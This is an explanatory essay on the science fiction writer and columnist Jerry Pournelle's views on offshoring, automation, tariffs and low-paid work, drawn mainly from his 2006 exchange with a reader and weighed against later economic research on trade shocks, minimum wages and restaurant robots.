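# Jerry Pournelle on automation, robots and the future of work

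## Who was Jerry Pournelle, and what was Chaos Manor?

Jerry Pournelle (1933–2017) was an American science fiction writer and computer columnist, and one of the first bloggers. He called both his Los Angeles house and his website Chaos Manor. On the website, from 1998 until his death, he commented on politics, technology and whatever his readers wrote to him about. He also wrote there about work, particularly what happens to American workers when a machine takes over their job or an employer moves it to another country. He was a computer enthusiast who had spent years among engineers, and a conservative who distrusted government agencies and had little patience with the usual economic case for free trade.

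Pournelle grew up near Memphis, Tennessee, served in the US Army during the Korean War and then studied at the University of Washington. Accounts of his degrees differ. *Jerry Pournelle (1933-2017)* (2017), the obituary in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, lists doctorates in psychology (1960) and political science (1964). The university's registrar records only the political science doctorate, along with a bachelor's and a master's degree in psychology. His first career was in fitting machines to people. At Boeing he headed the Human Factors Laboratory, which studied what the human body and mind can cope with inside a technical system. His group measured how much heat an astronaut could stand and ran experiments that led to the certification of the Boeing 707's passenger oxygen system. He also did operations research, which uses mathematics to choose between plans or designs. In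 1964 he moved to the Aerospace Corporation to edit Project 75, a study that advised the Air Force on which missile technologies to invest in, and he later worked on the Apollo programme at North American Rockwell.

Pournelle became a freelance writer in 1970. His best-known novels are those he wrote with Larry Niven, including *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974) and *Footfall*, which topped the *New York Times* best-seller list in 1986. He also worked on a Los Angeles mayoral campaign in 1969, and around 1980 he helped found a citizens' council on space policy whose papers contributed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield.

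Many readers first knew Pournelle from *BYTE*, a computer magazine where he wrote as a user, while most of the other writers built hardware or wrote software. His column began in July 1980, and with rare exceptions he refused to discuss anything he had not installed and run at home. In 1984 the magazine renamed it "Computing at Chaos Manor" and added a letters column, "Chaos Manor Mail". For much of 1984 and 1985 he also wrote a monthly column for *Popular Computing* on how small computers were reshaping society, so he had been writing about that question for well over a decade before he had a website.

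### How the site worked

Chaos Manor followed the pattern of the magazine column. The "View" held Pournelle's own commentary, and the "Mail" held readers' letters, often with his answers underneath. For years he numbered the pages by week. View 408, for instance, covers April 3–9, 2006, and a mail page has the same number. He had kept a similar journal in the 1980s on GEnie, a commercial online service that predated the web. He thought "blog" was an ugly word and said that the View was a place for writing rather than a collection of links. File 770, a science fiction news site, quotes him calling the View his "day book". The computer column ran separately as *Chaos Manor Reviews*.

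Pournelle's day book wasn't organized by topic, so a remark about jobs could appear in the middle of an entry like the one from the later years titled "Congressional Immunity and the Constitution; the Egregious Frum; space development; and other mail". Much of what he wrote was also a reply to a particular person. In June 2006 a reader from Wisconsin, Steve Erbach, sent him a long letter about lost manufacturing jobs, and later copied the exchange into his own blog, The Town Crank (2006). Erbach began by saying he had read most of Pournelle's earlier comments on the abandonment of the skilled worker, so Pournelle could be brief. Another reader, the novelist Francis Hamit, then sent the site a long response to a passing remark Erbach had made about book publishing.

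This makes Pournelle awkward to cite. He put some of his points as questions and tailored them to the letter he was answering, so a reply that sounds like settled doctrine may be only the part of his view that addressed that correspondent. He also printed many arguments by other people, including letters he disagreed with, so he didn't necessarily hold every idea that appeared on Chaos Manor.

### His politics and his optimism

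Pournelle accepted "paleoconservative" as a roughly accurate label. Paleoconservatives are on the American right, value tradition and settled communities, and are wary of foreign wars and often of free trade. He opposed both the Gulf War and the Iraq War, and said the money would have been better spent on energy technology. The fantasy novelist George R.R. Martin, who described himself as a bleeding-heart liberal, remembered him as a "rock-ribbed conservative/ libertarian". Those two positions can conflict when an owner wants to move a factory abroad. A libertarian would normally allow it, but judging by his replies to Erbach, Pournelle would have done so only reluctantly. In his doctoral dissertation, he had argued that a single left-right scale sorts political beliefs badly. He instead used one scale for a person's attitude to the state and another for confidence that rational planning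 can solve social problems.

Pournelle's optimism about technology predated the website. It shows in *A Step Farther Out*, a book he published around 1980, and in "The Brains Keep Coming", a 1980 magazine article about the future of computing. The blogger Jed (2016) revisited the article in *Pournelle on ebooks, from 1980* and judged some of its predictions remarkably accurate. Erbach, who loved the book, wrote to ask Pournelle whether he had abandoned its premises if he now believed that exporting jobs threatened a social catastrophe. Pournelle's reply didn't mention the book. The two positions are compatible, since someone may expect machines to make a country much richer and still worry about the people whose jobs it is exporting.

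### Two ways to lose a job

Erbach's letter cited the economist Walter Williams, who had asked what became of the switchboard operators of the 1970s. Operators connected telephone calls by hand, plugging cords into a board. Automatic exchanges connect calls with switches that respond to the caller's dialling, so nobody is paid to do it. Economists use the term *technological unemployment* when people are out of work because machines or software now do what they used to do for pay.

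A worker who assembles televisions in an American factory may instead lose the job because the company moves the assembly line to China. People still assemble the televisions, but they are in another country and earn less. This is *offshoring*, and it differs from the operator's case in who or what does the work now.

Either loss can lead to *structural unemployment*. If the operator finds a receptionist's job within two months, her hardship is brief. But if the vacancies all call for skills she lacks, or are in cities where she cannot afford to live, she may stay out of work for years, even while the economy as a whole is doing well. In a recession, by contrast, employers lay people off because customers have stopped buying, and they usually hire again when the customers come back.

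The broadest of these terms is *creative destruction*, which the economist Joseph Schumpeter made famous in the 1940s. It means that new industries and jobs replace old ones as an economy changes. People who use the phrase with approval argue that workers no longer needed in the old industry can make things nobody made before, and that over time almost everyone gains. Erbach, following Williams, applied the phrase to both the operator and the factory worker. Pournelle objected that the two losses were fundamentally different.

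Automation and offshoring often occur together. A company may automate half of a production line and send the other half abroad, and a count of lost factory jobs does not show how many were lost to each. The distinction still matters for reading Pournelle because his 2006 replies are mainly about offshoring, so it would be misleading to quote a sentence from them as his opinion of robots.

### The Iron Law of Bureaucracy

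Pournelle's most quoted idea about government is his Iron Law of Bureaucracy, which he worded in several ways over the years. In a version from View 408, reprinted in SurvivalBlog's *Editors' Quote of the Day* (2017), he wrote that any bureaucratic organisation contains some people who work for its actual goals and others who work for the organisation itself, and that "the second type of person will always gain control of the organization" and write its rules. His example was schools, where some teachers make sacrifices to teach children while the union representative protects any teacher, however incompetent. In a longer restatement he added that the second group also controls promotions. He put many of NASA's engineers and launch technicians in the first group, and even some of the agricultural scientists who advised Soviet collective farms. He put much of NASA's headquarters staff in the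 second.

Pournelle's "law" is more believable as a tendency. He supported it with examples, but because he said "always", one old agency still run by people who care about its purpose should be enough to refute it. A defender could still claim that those people were really serving the agency rather than its purpose, and no outside test settles which group an official belongs to. Large organisations tend to promote people who spend their days on budgets, rules and hiring, while good teachers and engineers are busy with other work.

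If Pournelle was right, programmes meant to help displaced workers would come to serve their own staff instead. A government programme to retrain people who have lost factory jobs might start with instructors who want their students to find work, but control would eventually pass to administrators whose posts depend on enrolment and next year's budget. They would have reason to count the people trained rather than the people hired, and no reason to report that the programme is no longer needed. An office that pays income support would undergo a similar change, since a shrinking caseload threatens its staff's jobs.

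That chain of reasoning is an inference from the Iron Law, and Pournelle did not draw it in his replies to Erbach. Erbach came close to it in his first letter, where he wondered whether a 10% tariff might pay for job training, but then feared that the result would be one more bureaucracy that "would never close up shop" and would ask for a larger budget every year. On his own blog he went further and blamed the Iron Law for the loss of American manufacturing, arguing that regulators had priced the country out of the market. This stretches the idea a long way. Pournelle's claim is about who ends up in charge inside an organisation, and it does not follow that the organisation will regulate everyone else more heavily. The law also does not settle whether workers would be better off with a badly run programme or with none.

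### His own words and other people's

Pournelle kept a public journal for nineteen years, but he is surprisingly hard to quote on work. The firmest evidence is a pair of replies that Erbach copied into The Town Crank, in which Pournelle discusses in his own words what a lost job costs the worker and the public. The replies come to us through Erbach, his correspondent, but Erbach posted them within weeks and is unlikely to have invented replies so critical of his own argument.

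Other evidence of Pournelle's views is second-hand. In *More on the decline of US neoliberalism*, the economist John Quiggin (2002) noted that Pournelle had interesting thoughts on the declining market for less-skilled labour in the United States, but did not quote them. In *Negative Payroll Tax*, Lawrence (2012) reported that Pournelle occasionally reminded his readers that unemployment benefits amount to paying people to be unemployed, and that rules on wages and working conditions penalise employers for hiring. According to Lawrence, Pournelle usually summed this up by saying that a government gets more of whatever it subsidises and less of whatever it taxes. This sounds like Pournelle and fits the worry about public dependency in his 2006 replies, but the wording is Lawrence's. The negative payroll tax is also Lawrence's own proposal, which he developed from an email he wrote and Pournelle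 posted.

Only one of these reports involves a robot, and it is the thinnest. In *Raises to Zero*, the blogger who signs himself TOF (2014) credited Chaos Manor with two news items, Seattle's $15 minimum wage and a machine that makes hamburgers to order. He then raised his own question, whether low-skilled young workers would get a raise or lose their jobs, but did not report what Pournelle thought of either item. The reports may also not be fully independent of one another, because Quiggin thanked a Peter Lawrence for drawing his attention to Pournelle's comments. This was quite possibly the P.M. Lawrence who wrote about the payroll tax ten years later.

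Pournelle also gave long interviews in his last decade. The published topics of his hour on the podcast The Future And You (2009) include his friendship with Robert Heinlein, the fall of the Soviet Union and his recovery from cancer, but not automation. The broadcaster Leo Laporte interviewed him twice, but the listings for TWiT's *Jerry Pournelle, Part 1* (2013) and TWiT's *Jerry Pournelle, Part 2* (2013) give no topics.

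Pournelle wrote more about jobs than these few documents contain. Erbach had been following a run of comments before he sent his letter, and Lawrence described a point that Pournelle made repeatedly. The absence of a topic from the quotations is therefore weak evidence that he hadn't thought about it. It is also risky to treat the 2006 replies as his final view, because he kept writing for eleven more years and may well have changed his mind.

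## Why did he think economists undercounted the cost of a lost job?

Pournelle thought economists counted what importers and shoppers gain when a factory moves abroad, but not what taxpayers and laid-off workers lose. He called the workers' loss *anomie*, a term from sociology for lacking purpose or ties to the people around you. He made the argument in his two 2006 replies to Steve Erbach on The Town Crank.

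In his first letter, Erbach asked what should be done about skilled workers whose jobs had gone to Asia, but he mostly argued for leaving things alone. He thought the harm to people would resolve itself over time. Borrowing from Walter Williams, he asked whether anyone should have rescued the makers of buggy whips, whalebone corsets or lamp oil. He also asked what, if anything, should be done about Pournelle's own trade if readers gave up hardbacks for paperbacks, then for e-books and finally for video.

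Pournelle said that maximising consumption is clearly the proper goal "if one's god is Mammon". He had argued about this the week before with an old friend, the economist David Friedman, and said he had the same conversation with every economist. He would ask what free trade really costs once politics comes into it, and in particular what anomie costs, but he had never heard an answer.

### The uncounted costs

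Pournelle argued mostly through questions in his reply. When a job goes abroad, the gains go to the firms that import and sell the goods and to their customers. Other people must support the displaced worker, and Pournelle asked who pays for his "place at the public trough". The worker, who used to be independent and pay taxes, now "knows that he is no longer contributing to his society" and is no longer his family's breadwinner. He also has a new reason to vote for more social spending, because that is the only way he can get a raise. If economists leave out these effects, they overstate the gains from trade.

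An economist would correct one part of the sum, because adding the benefits to the lost wages counts the benefits twice. Suppose a worker loses a $40,000 job and draws $15,000 a year in benefits. Taxpayers are $15,000 poorer, but the worker has the money, so the country as a whole hasn't lost it. The country has lost the $40,000 of work he used to do, plus the cost of collecting the tax and running the benefits office.

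That correction doesn't weaken Pournelle's case much, because his case was largely about who bears the losses and how dependency affects a person. A million shoppers may each save a few dollars on a television while one town loses its main employer, and the total can be positive but show very little about how the town fared.

### A job nobody needs and a job somebody else does

Pournelle also complained that economists failed to distinguish jobs lost because people stopped needing a product, such as buggy whips, from jobs lost to overseas sweatshops. Those sweatshops pollute their surroundings and pay paltry wages, even if the wages are the best in the region. He agreed that ending poverty in Canton, China was a good thing, "but is it good for Canton, Ohio?"

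When Erbach asked whether exported jobs were really so different from earlier losses, Pournelle replied that a job that disappears because nobody needs it is fundamentally different from one that goes to a place with "no environmental laws, no minimum wages, no health care". He compared exporting a job to importing slaves to do a man's work and then conscripting the man to help suppress them. He didn't describe the upheaval he expected.

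The comparison is extravagant because slaves can't refuse the work, whereas many people in poor countries take factory jobs because they pay better than anything else nearby, as Pournelle's own remark about regional wages implies. But it does show his concern that displaced workers lose to competitors who work under different rules, and then have to help pay for the arrangement.

Pournelle's distinction between exported and automated jobs has to rest on the unequal rules, because anomie, or loss of purpose, is as much a reason to worry about one as the other. A welder whose employer buys a robot may draw the same benefits as one whose employer moves to China, lose the same standing at home and have the same reason to vote for social spending.

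That argument is respectable on pollution. If a factory saves money by moving to a place where it can dump solvents in the river, part of the saving is a cost shifted to people downstream, which economists don't count as efficiency. The argument is weaker on wages. Pay in a poor country is low mainly because workers there produce less and have few better offers, and would stay low for some time even under a decent labour code. Pournelle's reasoning also implies that moving a plant to Germany, which has strict rules too, is no worse than automating it. He didn't say whether he accepted that.

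The economist Scott Sumner denied that there was any difference between moving jobs abroad and automating them. Writing on Econlib in December 2016, he imagined an Indiana air-conditioner factory with 2,000 workers that could either move 1,000 jobs to Mexico or automate so that 1,000 workers could make as much as 2,000 had. If it moves the jobs, Americans import more air conditioners, which tends to lower the dollar and help exporters. Perhaps 200 new jobs appear in export industries and 800 in others such as home building, restaurants and health care. If it automates, perhaps 200 people find work building the machines and 800 find it in those same other industries. Sumner conceded that the new jobs might not go to the people who lost the old ones, but said this was just as true of automation.

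Sumner's figures are only illustrative, and he assumed that the central bank would keep total spending from falling. A reader, Benjamin Kennedy, replied with a position close to Pournelle's. Kennedy wrote that people accept losing to a machine, but that moving a factory to exploit weaker regulation takes a job from one person and gives it to another. Sumner replied that the issues were the same and the public needed to learn this. When Kennedy objected that nobody can call a sense of fairness incorrect, Sumner said he had only meant that people were wrong about the facts. That mostly leaves Pournelle's complaint unanswered, because someone can accept all of Sumner's job numbers and still think the competition unfair.

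Another reader, who signed as Pajser, suggested a different reason to treat the cases separately. If robots replace everyone, the output stays in the country and the government can tax it to support people, but if the factories leave, much of the tax base leaves with them. Lawrence, the correspondent who proposed the negative payroll tax, made a similar point when he called outsourcing a giveaway of one country's tax base to another. This would give Pournelle a distinction that doesn't depend on sweatshops, though only a partial one, because the company's American shareholders still owe tax on their profits and workers who find new jobs still pay tax.

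Erbach thought the unequal rules supported his view that regulation had driven the jobs away. In his last letter he cited Paul Johnson's history of the United States, which puts the growth in American manufacturing productivity between 1967 and 1977 at 27%, compared with 70% in West Germany, 72% in France and 107% in Japan. These figures are weak support for his view, because West Germany and France were not lightly regulated and all three countries were still catching up with American methods.

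The Town Crank has no reply from Pournelle to this letter. He might have agreed with some of it, since Lawrence reported that he thought rules on pay and working conditions penalised employers for hiring. But his description of the sweatshop doesn't read like a recommendation to copy it. Taxing the imports or relaxing the rules at home could even out unequal rules, and there is no preference for either in the 2006 replies.

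### What happened to the displaced workers

Erbach's best objection was that Pournelle had offered a false choice between a worker keeping his job and going on the dole. Most people who lose a job eventually find another. *The Economist*, quoted in Econlib (2004) two years before the exchange, put the normal turnover of American jobs at more than two million a month and called outsourcing a tiny part of it. Pournelle didn't address the objection in his second reply. He could have answered that job turnover across the country does little to help a fifty-year-old toolmaker in Ohio who can't sell his house.

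Williams's example of farming is an argument for patience over a much longer period. In 1900, 41% of Americans worked in agriculture, and by Erbach's figure only 2% did a century later. Williams asked who would have made the goods that nobody had imagined in 1900 if technology hadn't destroyed those jobs. He thought the same held for jobs lost to voluntary trade with other countries.

Farming shrank slowly, however. According to Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market*, farm work was still close to a tenth of American jobs around the middle of the twentieth century and fell below that by the 1960s. A decline over two generations happens partly because farmers' children take other work, but when a plant closes, everyone in it needs a job at once. Farm workers could also move to factories. The computer writer Robert Bruce Thompson argued in *Monday, 10 November 2014*, a post on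 his online journal, that people leaving the factories have nowhere similar to go because the economy now needs only the very bright. He said he had put this to Pournelle many years earlier and that Pournelle "conceded the point". This is Thompson's recollection of an argument he believed he had won, so it deserves some caution.

Economists later measured much of what Pournelle had accused them of ignoring. In *The China Syndrome*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed with Chinese imports to those whose industries didn't. Imports might also have risen because Americans were buying more, so the economists used China's sales to other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase caused by changes in China. Between 1990 and 2007, the exposed places had higher unemployment, lower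 wages and more people who had stopped looking for work. Import competition accounted for about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment.

They also found that for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, annual government payments in an area rose by about $58 per resident. Much of the increase was medical, disability and retirement spending. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme that retrains and supports workers displaced by imports, accounted for less than a dollar of it.

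Sumner dismissed this line of research because it compares places with one another. If Ohio loses jobs and Texas gains them, the comparison shows that Ohio did worse than Texas, but not how many jobs the country gained or lost overall. This is a reasonable objection to the estimate of a quarter, but a weaker one against Pournelle, who was asking what happens to the people in Ohio.

Other free traders say that technology caused most of the job losses. Henderson (2024), in *Why Trade Should Be Free*, pointed out that American manufacturing output was only 6.4% below its 2007 record, while manufacturing employment was 33.9% below its 1979 peak. One of Sumner's readers had already challenged this kind of comparison, citing the economist Susan Houseman to argue that manufacturing productivity outside the computer industry had been roughly flat since the late 1990s. Official statistics count a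 faster chip as more output, so a boom in computing can hide stagnation in the rest of manufacturing.

In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared how trade and technology affected jobs. Places that competed with Chinese imports lost employment, particularly in manufacturing and among people without a college degree. Places with many routine jobs that computers could take over lost mid-level jobs but had no net fall in employment. This is good evidence for Pournelle's instinct that losing jobs to trade differs from losing them to technology, at least from 1980 to 2007. But it doesn't support his reason, since the comparison doesn't depend on Chinese labour or environmental law. Imports affected particular industries in particular towns very quickly, while computers changed office and factory work nearly everywhere.

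*Places versus People*, a 2025 follow-up by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and colleagues, tracked individual workers from 2000 to 2019. Total employment in the exposed places more than recovered after 2010, as Williams would have predicted. But the new jobs went mainly to immigrants and people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived, and many were in lower-paid services. Most of the former factory workers stayed, but few shared in the recovery. Erbach was right that the town would find something else to do, but Pournelle had reason to worry about the people who had lost their jobs.

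Some of the research comes close to measuring anomie. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that import competition that hit men's jobs reduced marriage and raised the share of children living in poor single-parent households. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied Congress's decision in 2000 to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcohol-related liver disease rose in counties more exposed to the change, relative to less exposed counties, particularly among working-age white people.

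Automation appears to have a similar effect. In *Death by Robots?* (2022), Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani estimated that each additional industrial robot per thousand workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54. Deaths are a crude measure of lost purpose, and local drug supplies also affect them. Still, one would expect this result if losing a job causes anomie regardless of who or what does the job afterwards.

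Pournelle's prediction about voting was less accurate, because many of the voters he expected to demand more social spending backed politicians who opposed it. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, 2020) found that trade-exposed counties with white majorities became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed counties where minorities were the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats.

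### The limited tariff

In the letter, Erbach credits Pournelle with suggesting a limited tariff and discusses a rate of 10%, which would raise revenue and give domestic producers some protection. Neither of Pournelle's replies mentions the tariff, so the exchange doesn't show how he would have designed it or which goods it would have covered.

A low tariff can't both raise revenue and save many jobs. Suppose a television costs $200 to import and $300 to make in Ohio. A 10% tariff raises the import's price to $220, which brings the government $20 a set but leaves the Ohio factory closed. A 50% tariff would reopen the factory, but few people would then buy the import, so the tariff would raise almost nothing. A 10% tariff would save jobs only in industries that were already close to competitive.

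Erbach doubted that it would save even those, because higher prices would reduce sales. He offered to bet that any struggling industry protected by a 10% tariff would employ fewer people after ten years than at the start. He modelled the bet on the one the economist Julian Simon made with the biologist Paul Ehrlich over commodity prices. Erbach would probably have won, but the bet wouldn't have settled much, because a protected industry can lose jobs more slowly than it would have without the tariff.

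Economists usually object that a tariff moves jobs around. Econlib's *Breaking the Symmetry Free Trade Edition* quotes the economist Alan Blinder's phrase for this, "job swapping". When Americans buy fewer foreign cars, foreigners earn fewer dollars to spend on American corn. According to a reply to a reader on Friedman's newsletter, apparently by Friedman himself, the result is more jobs for car workers, fewer for farm workers and gas drillers, and less to share out because the country produces things less efficiently. Friedman allowed that a wise and benevolent government might sometimes impose a tariff, but he complained that much of the support for tariffs rests on economic errors refuted two centuries ago.

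This is a serious difficulty for Pournelle, because a farm worker who loses his job to a tariff can suffer anomie too. He did have an answer to another common argument. The Hoover Institution's *Trade, Technology, And Jobs* (2019) compares a trade barrier to a ban on a new invention, but in Pournelle's view, a factory that is cheaper because it is allowed to pollute involves no new invention.

The United States has since tried tariffs much larger than 10%. In Krugman's interview *Talking with Chad Bown*, Bown, a trade economist, says that average American tariffs on Chinese goods rose from 3% to almost 20% during Donald Trump's first term. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, compared manufacturing industries that were more and less exposed to the tariffs. In a heavily exposed industry, relative to a lightly exposed one, protection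 from imports raised employment by about 0.3%, but more expensive imported parts and materials lowered it by about 1.1%, and other countries' retaliation lowered it by about 0.7%. Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024), in *Help for the Heartland?*, found no gain or loss of jobs in the places the tariffs protected, and clear losses from retaliation, mostly in farming.

Those tariffs were aimed largely at one country and provoked a trade war, so they are an imperfect guide to the effects of a low general tariff. The across-the-board 10% tariff that Trump settled on in April 2025 matches Erbach's figure, but he also imposed much higher duties on China and separate tariffs on cars, Canada and Mexico. Any change in factory jobs since then reflects all of these tariffs together.

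### Supporting people who lose their jobs

In the replies to Erbach, public support is part of the harm of losing a job. A larger cheque won't fix a worker's trouble if the trouble is that he no longer contributes anything. Pournelle proposed neither retraining nor a basic income. Thompson favoured a basic income, with a penalty for having a third child, but presented it as his own idea, not as something Pournelle had conceded.

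Lawrence's payroll tax is the closest thing to a remedy in the correspondence around Pournelle. The government would raise the tax that employers pay and give them a fixed credit for every hour each person works, excluding overtime. Suppose an unemployed person costs the public $10,000 a year and the credit for a full-time worker is also $10,000. An employer who lays someone off loses the credit and so pays $10,000 more in tax, which covers the benefits. An employer who hires someone saves the same amount. Lawrence is probably the later commenter on Erbach's blog who mentions emailing Pournelle, but his article doesn't report what Pournelle thought of the plan.

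This would make the company that caused Pournelle's uncounted cost pay for it, whether the company had bought a robot or moved the work abroad. It would also keep more people in jobs, which matters if the harm is anomie. Lawrence cited modelling by the economist Kim Swales in which both employment and national income rose. But he admitted that he was still working out how the scheme would interact with other countries' taxes and subsidies. That is the hard part for exported jobs, because a company that moves abroad entirely may no longer pay the tax.

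## What did he say about robots and low-paid work, and has it held up?

We know Pournelle's comments on low-paid work mainly from two short blog posts. John Quiggin wrote one in October 2002 about less-skilled labour, and the science fiction novelist Michael Flynn, blogging as TOF, wrote the other in June 2014 about Seattle's minimum wage and the hamburger machine. Neither quoted a forecast of how many jobs robots would take, by what date or at what price, so we can only check the trends behind the posts. Less-skilled workers were in trouble in 2002, but machines have taken far fewer restaurant jobs since 2014 than Flynn's post suggested they might.

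### Disability benefits and hidden joblessness

According to Quiggin, Pournelle had linked to a *New York Times* article on the growth of disability benefits. These benefits affect the unemployment rate because, with few exceptions, the government counts a person without a job as unemployed only if he is available for work and has looked for it in the past four weeks. Someone who stops looking and lives on a disability cheque is counted as outside the labour force instead.

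Suppose a town has 940 people in work and 60 looking for work, an unemployment rate of 6%. If 20 of the 60 go onto disability benefits and stop looking, the town has 40 unemployed in a labour force of 980, and the rate falls to 4.1% even though the number of people in work is still 940.

Other people were worrying about this in the same month. WBUR's radio discussion *Jobless in America* (2002) covered the roughly two million Americans who had left the labour market and weren't counted in the official unemployment rate. One guest, the economist Kevin Murphy, had found with Chinhui Juhn and Robert Topel that men's low unemployment in the late 1990s was misleading because so many men had stopped looking for work.

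In *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment* (2003), David Autor and Mark Duggan measured how disability benefits contributed to people leaving the labour force. Between 1984 and 2001 the share of working-age adults receiving Social Security Disability Insurance rose by 60%, although Americans' health was improving. The economists attributed this to three changes. Congress had loosened the medical test in 1984, giving more weight to pain and mental illness. Employers wanted fewer less-skilled workers. The benefit formula also adjusted a worker's past earnings for growth in average wages. Because low wages were growing more slowly than the average, benefits rose relative to what a low-paid worker could earn. Autor and Duggan estimated that these changes together doubled the chance that a high school dropout who lost his job would leave the labour force, and lowered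 the unemployment rate by half a percentage point.

The new claimants weren't necessarily faking. A roofer with a bad back may put up with the pain while he has a job, and apply for benefits only when he loses it and nobody else will hire him. Edward Yelin explained in *Displaced Concern*, a 1989 article on work and disability, that officials can't establish a person's capacity to work as objectively as his age or income. They have to use judgement, and societies change their criteria over time, so disability programmes grow and shrink for reasons other than health.

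Pournelle had therefore picked a good indicator of trouble at the bottom of the labour market. But the number of disabled workers on the programme peaked at almost nine million in 2014 and fell to just over seven million within a decade, as jobs became easier to find, officials approved fewer claims and many older claimants moved onto retirement pensions.

### IQ or skills?

Quiggin agreed with much of the argument but not with what he called Pournelle's "IQ determinism". He seems to have meant the belief that intelligence largely decides what work people can do, and that they can do little to change it. On that view, an economy that needs fewer people for simple jobs has no place for those who can't learn harder ones, and retraining them mostly wastes money.

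Quiggin thought the belief wasn't central to the case, which would be "even stronger" if Pournelle talked about *human capital* instead. Economists use the term for everything that makes a person productive, including education and training as well as innate ability. Quiggin didn't explain why this would help, but one reason is that it covers more people. A theory about IQ has trouble explaining why a very bright toolmaker may lose most of his earning power when a computer-controlled lathe makes his training obsolete.

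The two versions also lead to different policies, and the evidence on training favours Quiggin's. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that train low-paid workers for jobs in particular industries. The programmes raised earnings by between an eighth and a third. But they screened applicants for basic skills and motivation, so the trials don't show that training would do as much for everybody.

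The market for less-skilled labour also recovered after the pandemic, which is hard to explain by a fixed shortage of ability. Employers competed for scarce workers, and pay rose fastest at the bottom. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that this undid roughly a third of the growth in the gap between high and low wages since 1980. This doesn't make Pournelle wrong about 2002, but low-paid workers hadn't become cleverer in three years, which suggests that a shortage of workers can substantially raise pay for people who, according to an IQ theory, have little to offer employers.

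### A $15 wage and a hamburger machine

Seattle's city council voted unanimously for a $15 minimum wage in June 2014. In a message posted by Ravitch (2014), the political scientist Peter Dreier called it the highest in the nation and said the idea had seemed radical and impractical only a year earlier. Meanwhile, Momentum Machines, a San Francisco start-up, was building a machine to make hamburgers to order at industrial speed.

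Flynn put the two news items side by side and asked whether youngsters in their first job would go from $9.35 an hour to $15, or "from $9.35 to no job at all". The question was Flynn's, but Pournelle may well have shared the worry, given what Lawrence reported of Pournelle's views on pay rules.

The argument was at least half a century old by then. Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage*, an excerpt from a 1965 lecture, quotes a mathematician's 1949 prediction that automation would bring "a decade or more of ruin and despair". Civilian employment instead rose from 59 million in 1949 to 63 million in 1955. The lecturer thought the minimum wage was a danger to jobs and automation wasn't, while Flynn worried that the minimum wage would bring on automation.

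Suppose, for example, that a burger machine costs $60,000 and replaces one cook who works 2,000 hours a year. At $9.35 an hour the cook costs $18,700 a year, so the machine pays for itself in 3.2 years. At $15 an hour the cook costs $30,000 a year, and the machine pays for itself in two years. One of Flynn's readers was amazed that anyone thought employers wouldn't install robots to avoid paying even $9.35. These figures support his view, because many businesses would be happy with a payback of 3.2 years.

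The calculation leaves out running costs, however, and they make the wage matter more. If maintenance and supervision cost $10,000 a year, the machine saves only $8,700 a year at the old wage and takes almost seven years to pay for itself, compared with $20,000 a year and three years at the new wage. A restaurant that opens for two shifts would recover its money sooner, but one that has to keep a cook on hand in case the machine breaks down might never recover it. A restaurant that sells only forty burgers an hour would also gain little from a machine that can make hundreds.

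The invented price turns out to be realistic. A robotic arm called Flippy cost at least $60,000, according to Slashdot's *Flippy the Robot Takes Over Burger Duties At California Restaurant*, a summary of a 2018 news report. But it did only part of a cook's job. One reader pointed out that it could only turn patties already on the grill, and that a person had to add the cheese. The restaurant took Flippy out of service after about a day in public because the robot and the staff around it couldn't keep up with the crowd. Its makers later concentrated on frying, a more repetitive job.

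Momentum Machines renamed itself Creator and opened a restaurant in San Francisco in 2018. People took the orders and kept the machine stocked while it ground the beef, sliced the toppings and assembled the burgers. The restaurant has since closed, and Creator never grew into a chain. The minimum wage was one reason to try the idea in San Francisco, but the economist David Neumark said in UC Irvine's *Why you should let a robot cook your next meal* (2018) that a scarcity of low-skilled workers, who couldn't afford to live in the city, also pushed up labour costs.

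Simpler devices spread further. *This Was the Year the Robot Takeover of Service Jobs Began* (merbs, 2018) described self-ordering kiosks arriving "in a big way" in fast food, and counted five new Amazon shops without cashiers, three of them in Seattle. By 2023 Amazon was closing some of those shops. The kiosks stayed. McDonald's also put them in states that still use the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so high minimum wages can't fully explain their spread. In 2023 the United States still had more than 3.5 million fast-food and counter workers.

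### What higher minimum wages did to jobs

Seattle phased in its $15 wage over several years, and two teams of economists soon disagreed about the early stages. In June 2017 the University of Washington team reported that the rise to as much as $13 in 2016 had increased hourly pay in low-wage jobs by about 3% but cut hours in those jobs by about 9%. By its estimate, the average low-wage worker lost $125 a month. The same month Michael Reich, Sylvia Allegretto and Anna Godoey at Berkeley found that pay in Seattle's restaurants had risen without a drop in employment.

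The results conflict less than they seem to. The Berkeley economists looked only at restaurants, and the Washington team also found little change in restaurant employment when it counted jobs at every wage. The large loss of hours it found was in jobs paying less than $19 an hour, across all industries. Seattle was booming, so some of those jobs had probably moved above $19 rather than disappeared, and the team later accepted that its method was likely to overstate the loss. It also left out most chains, because the state's records didn't show which of a company's branches were in the city.

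When the Washington team followed individual workers instead, it found that those already in low-wage jobs gained about $10 a week on average. All the gain went to the more experienced half. The others got higher hourly pay but fewer hours, so their weekly earnings stayed about the same. Fewer newcomers entered the workforce, which partly supports Flynn's concern for young people looking for a first job, although the study doesn't show that machines took their place.

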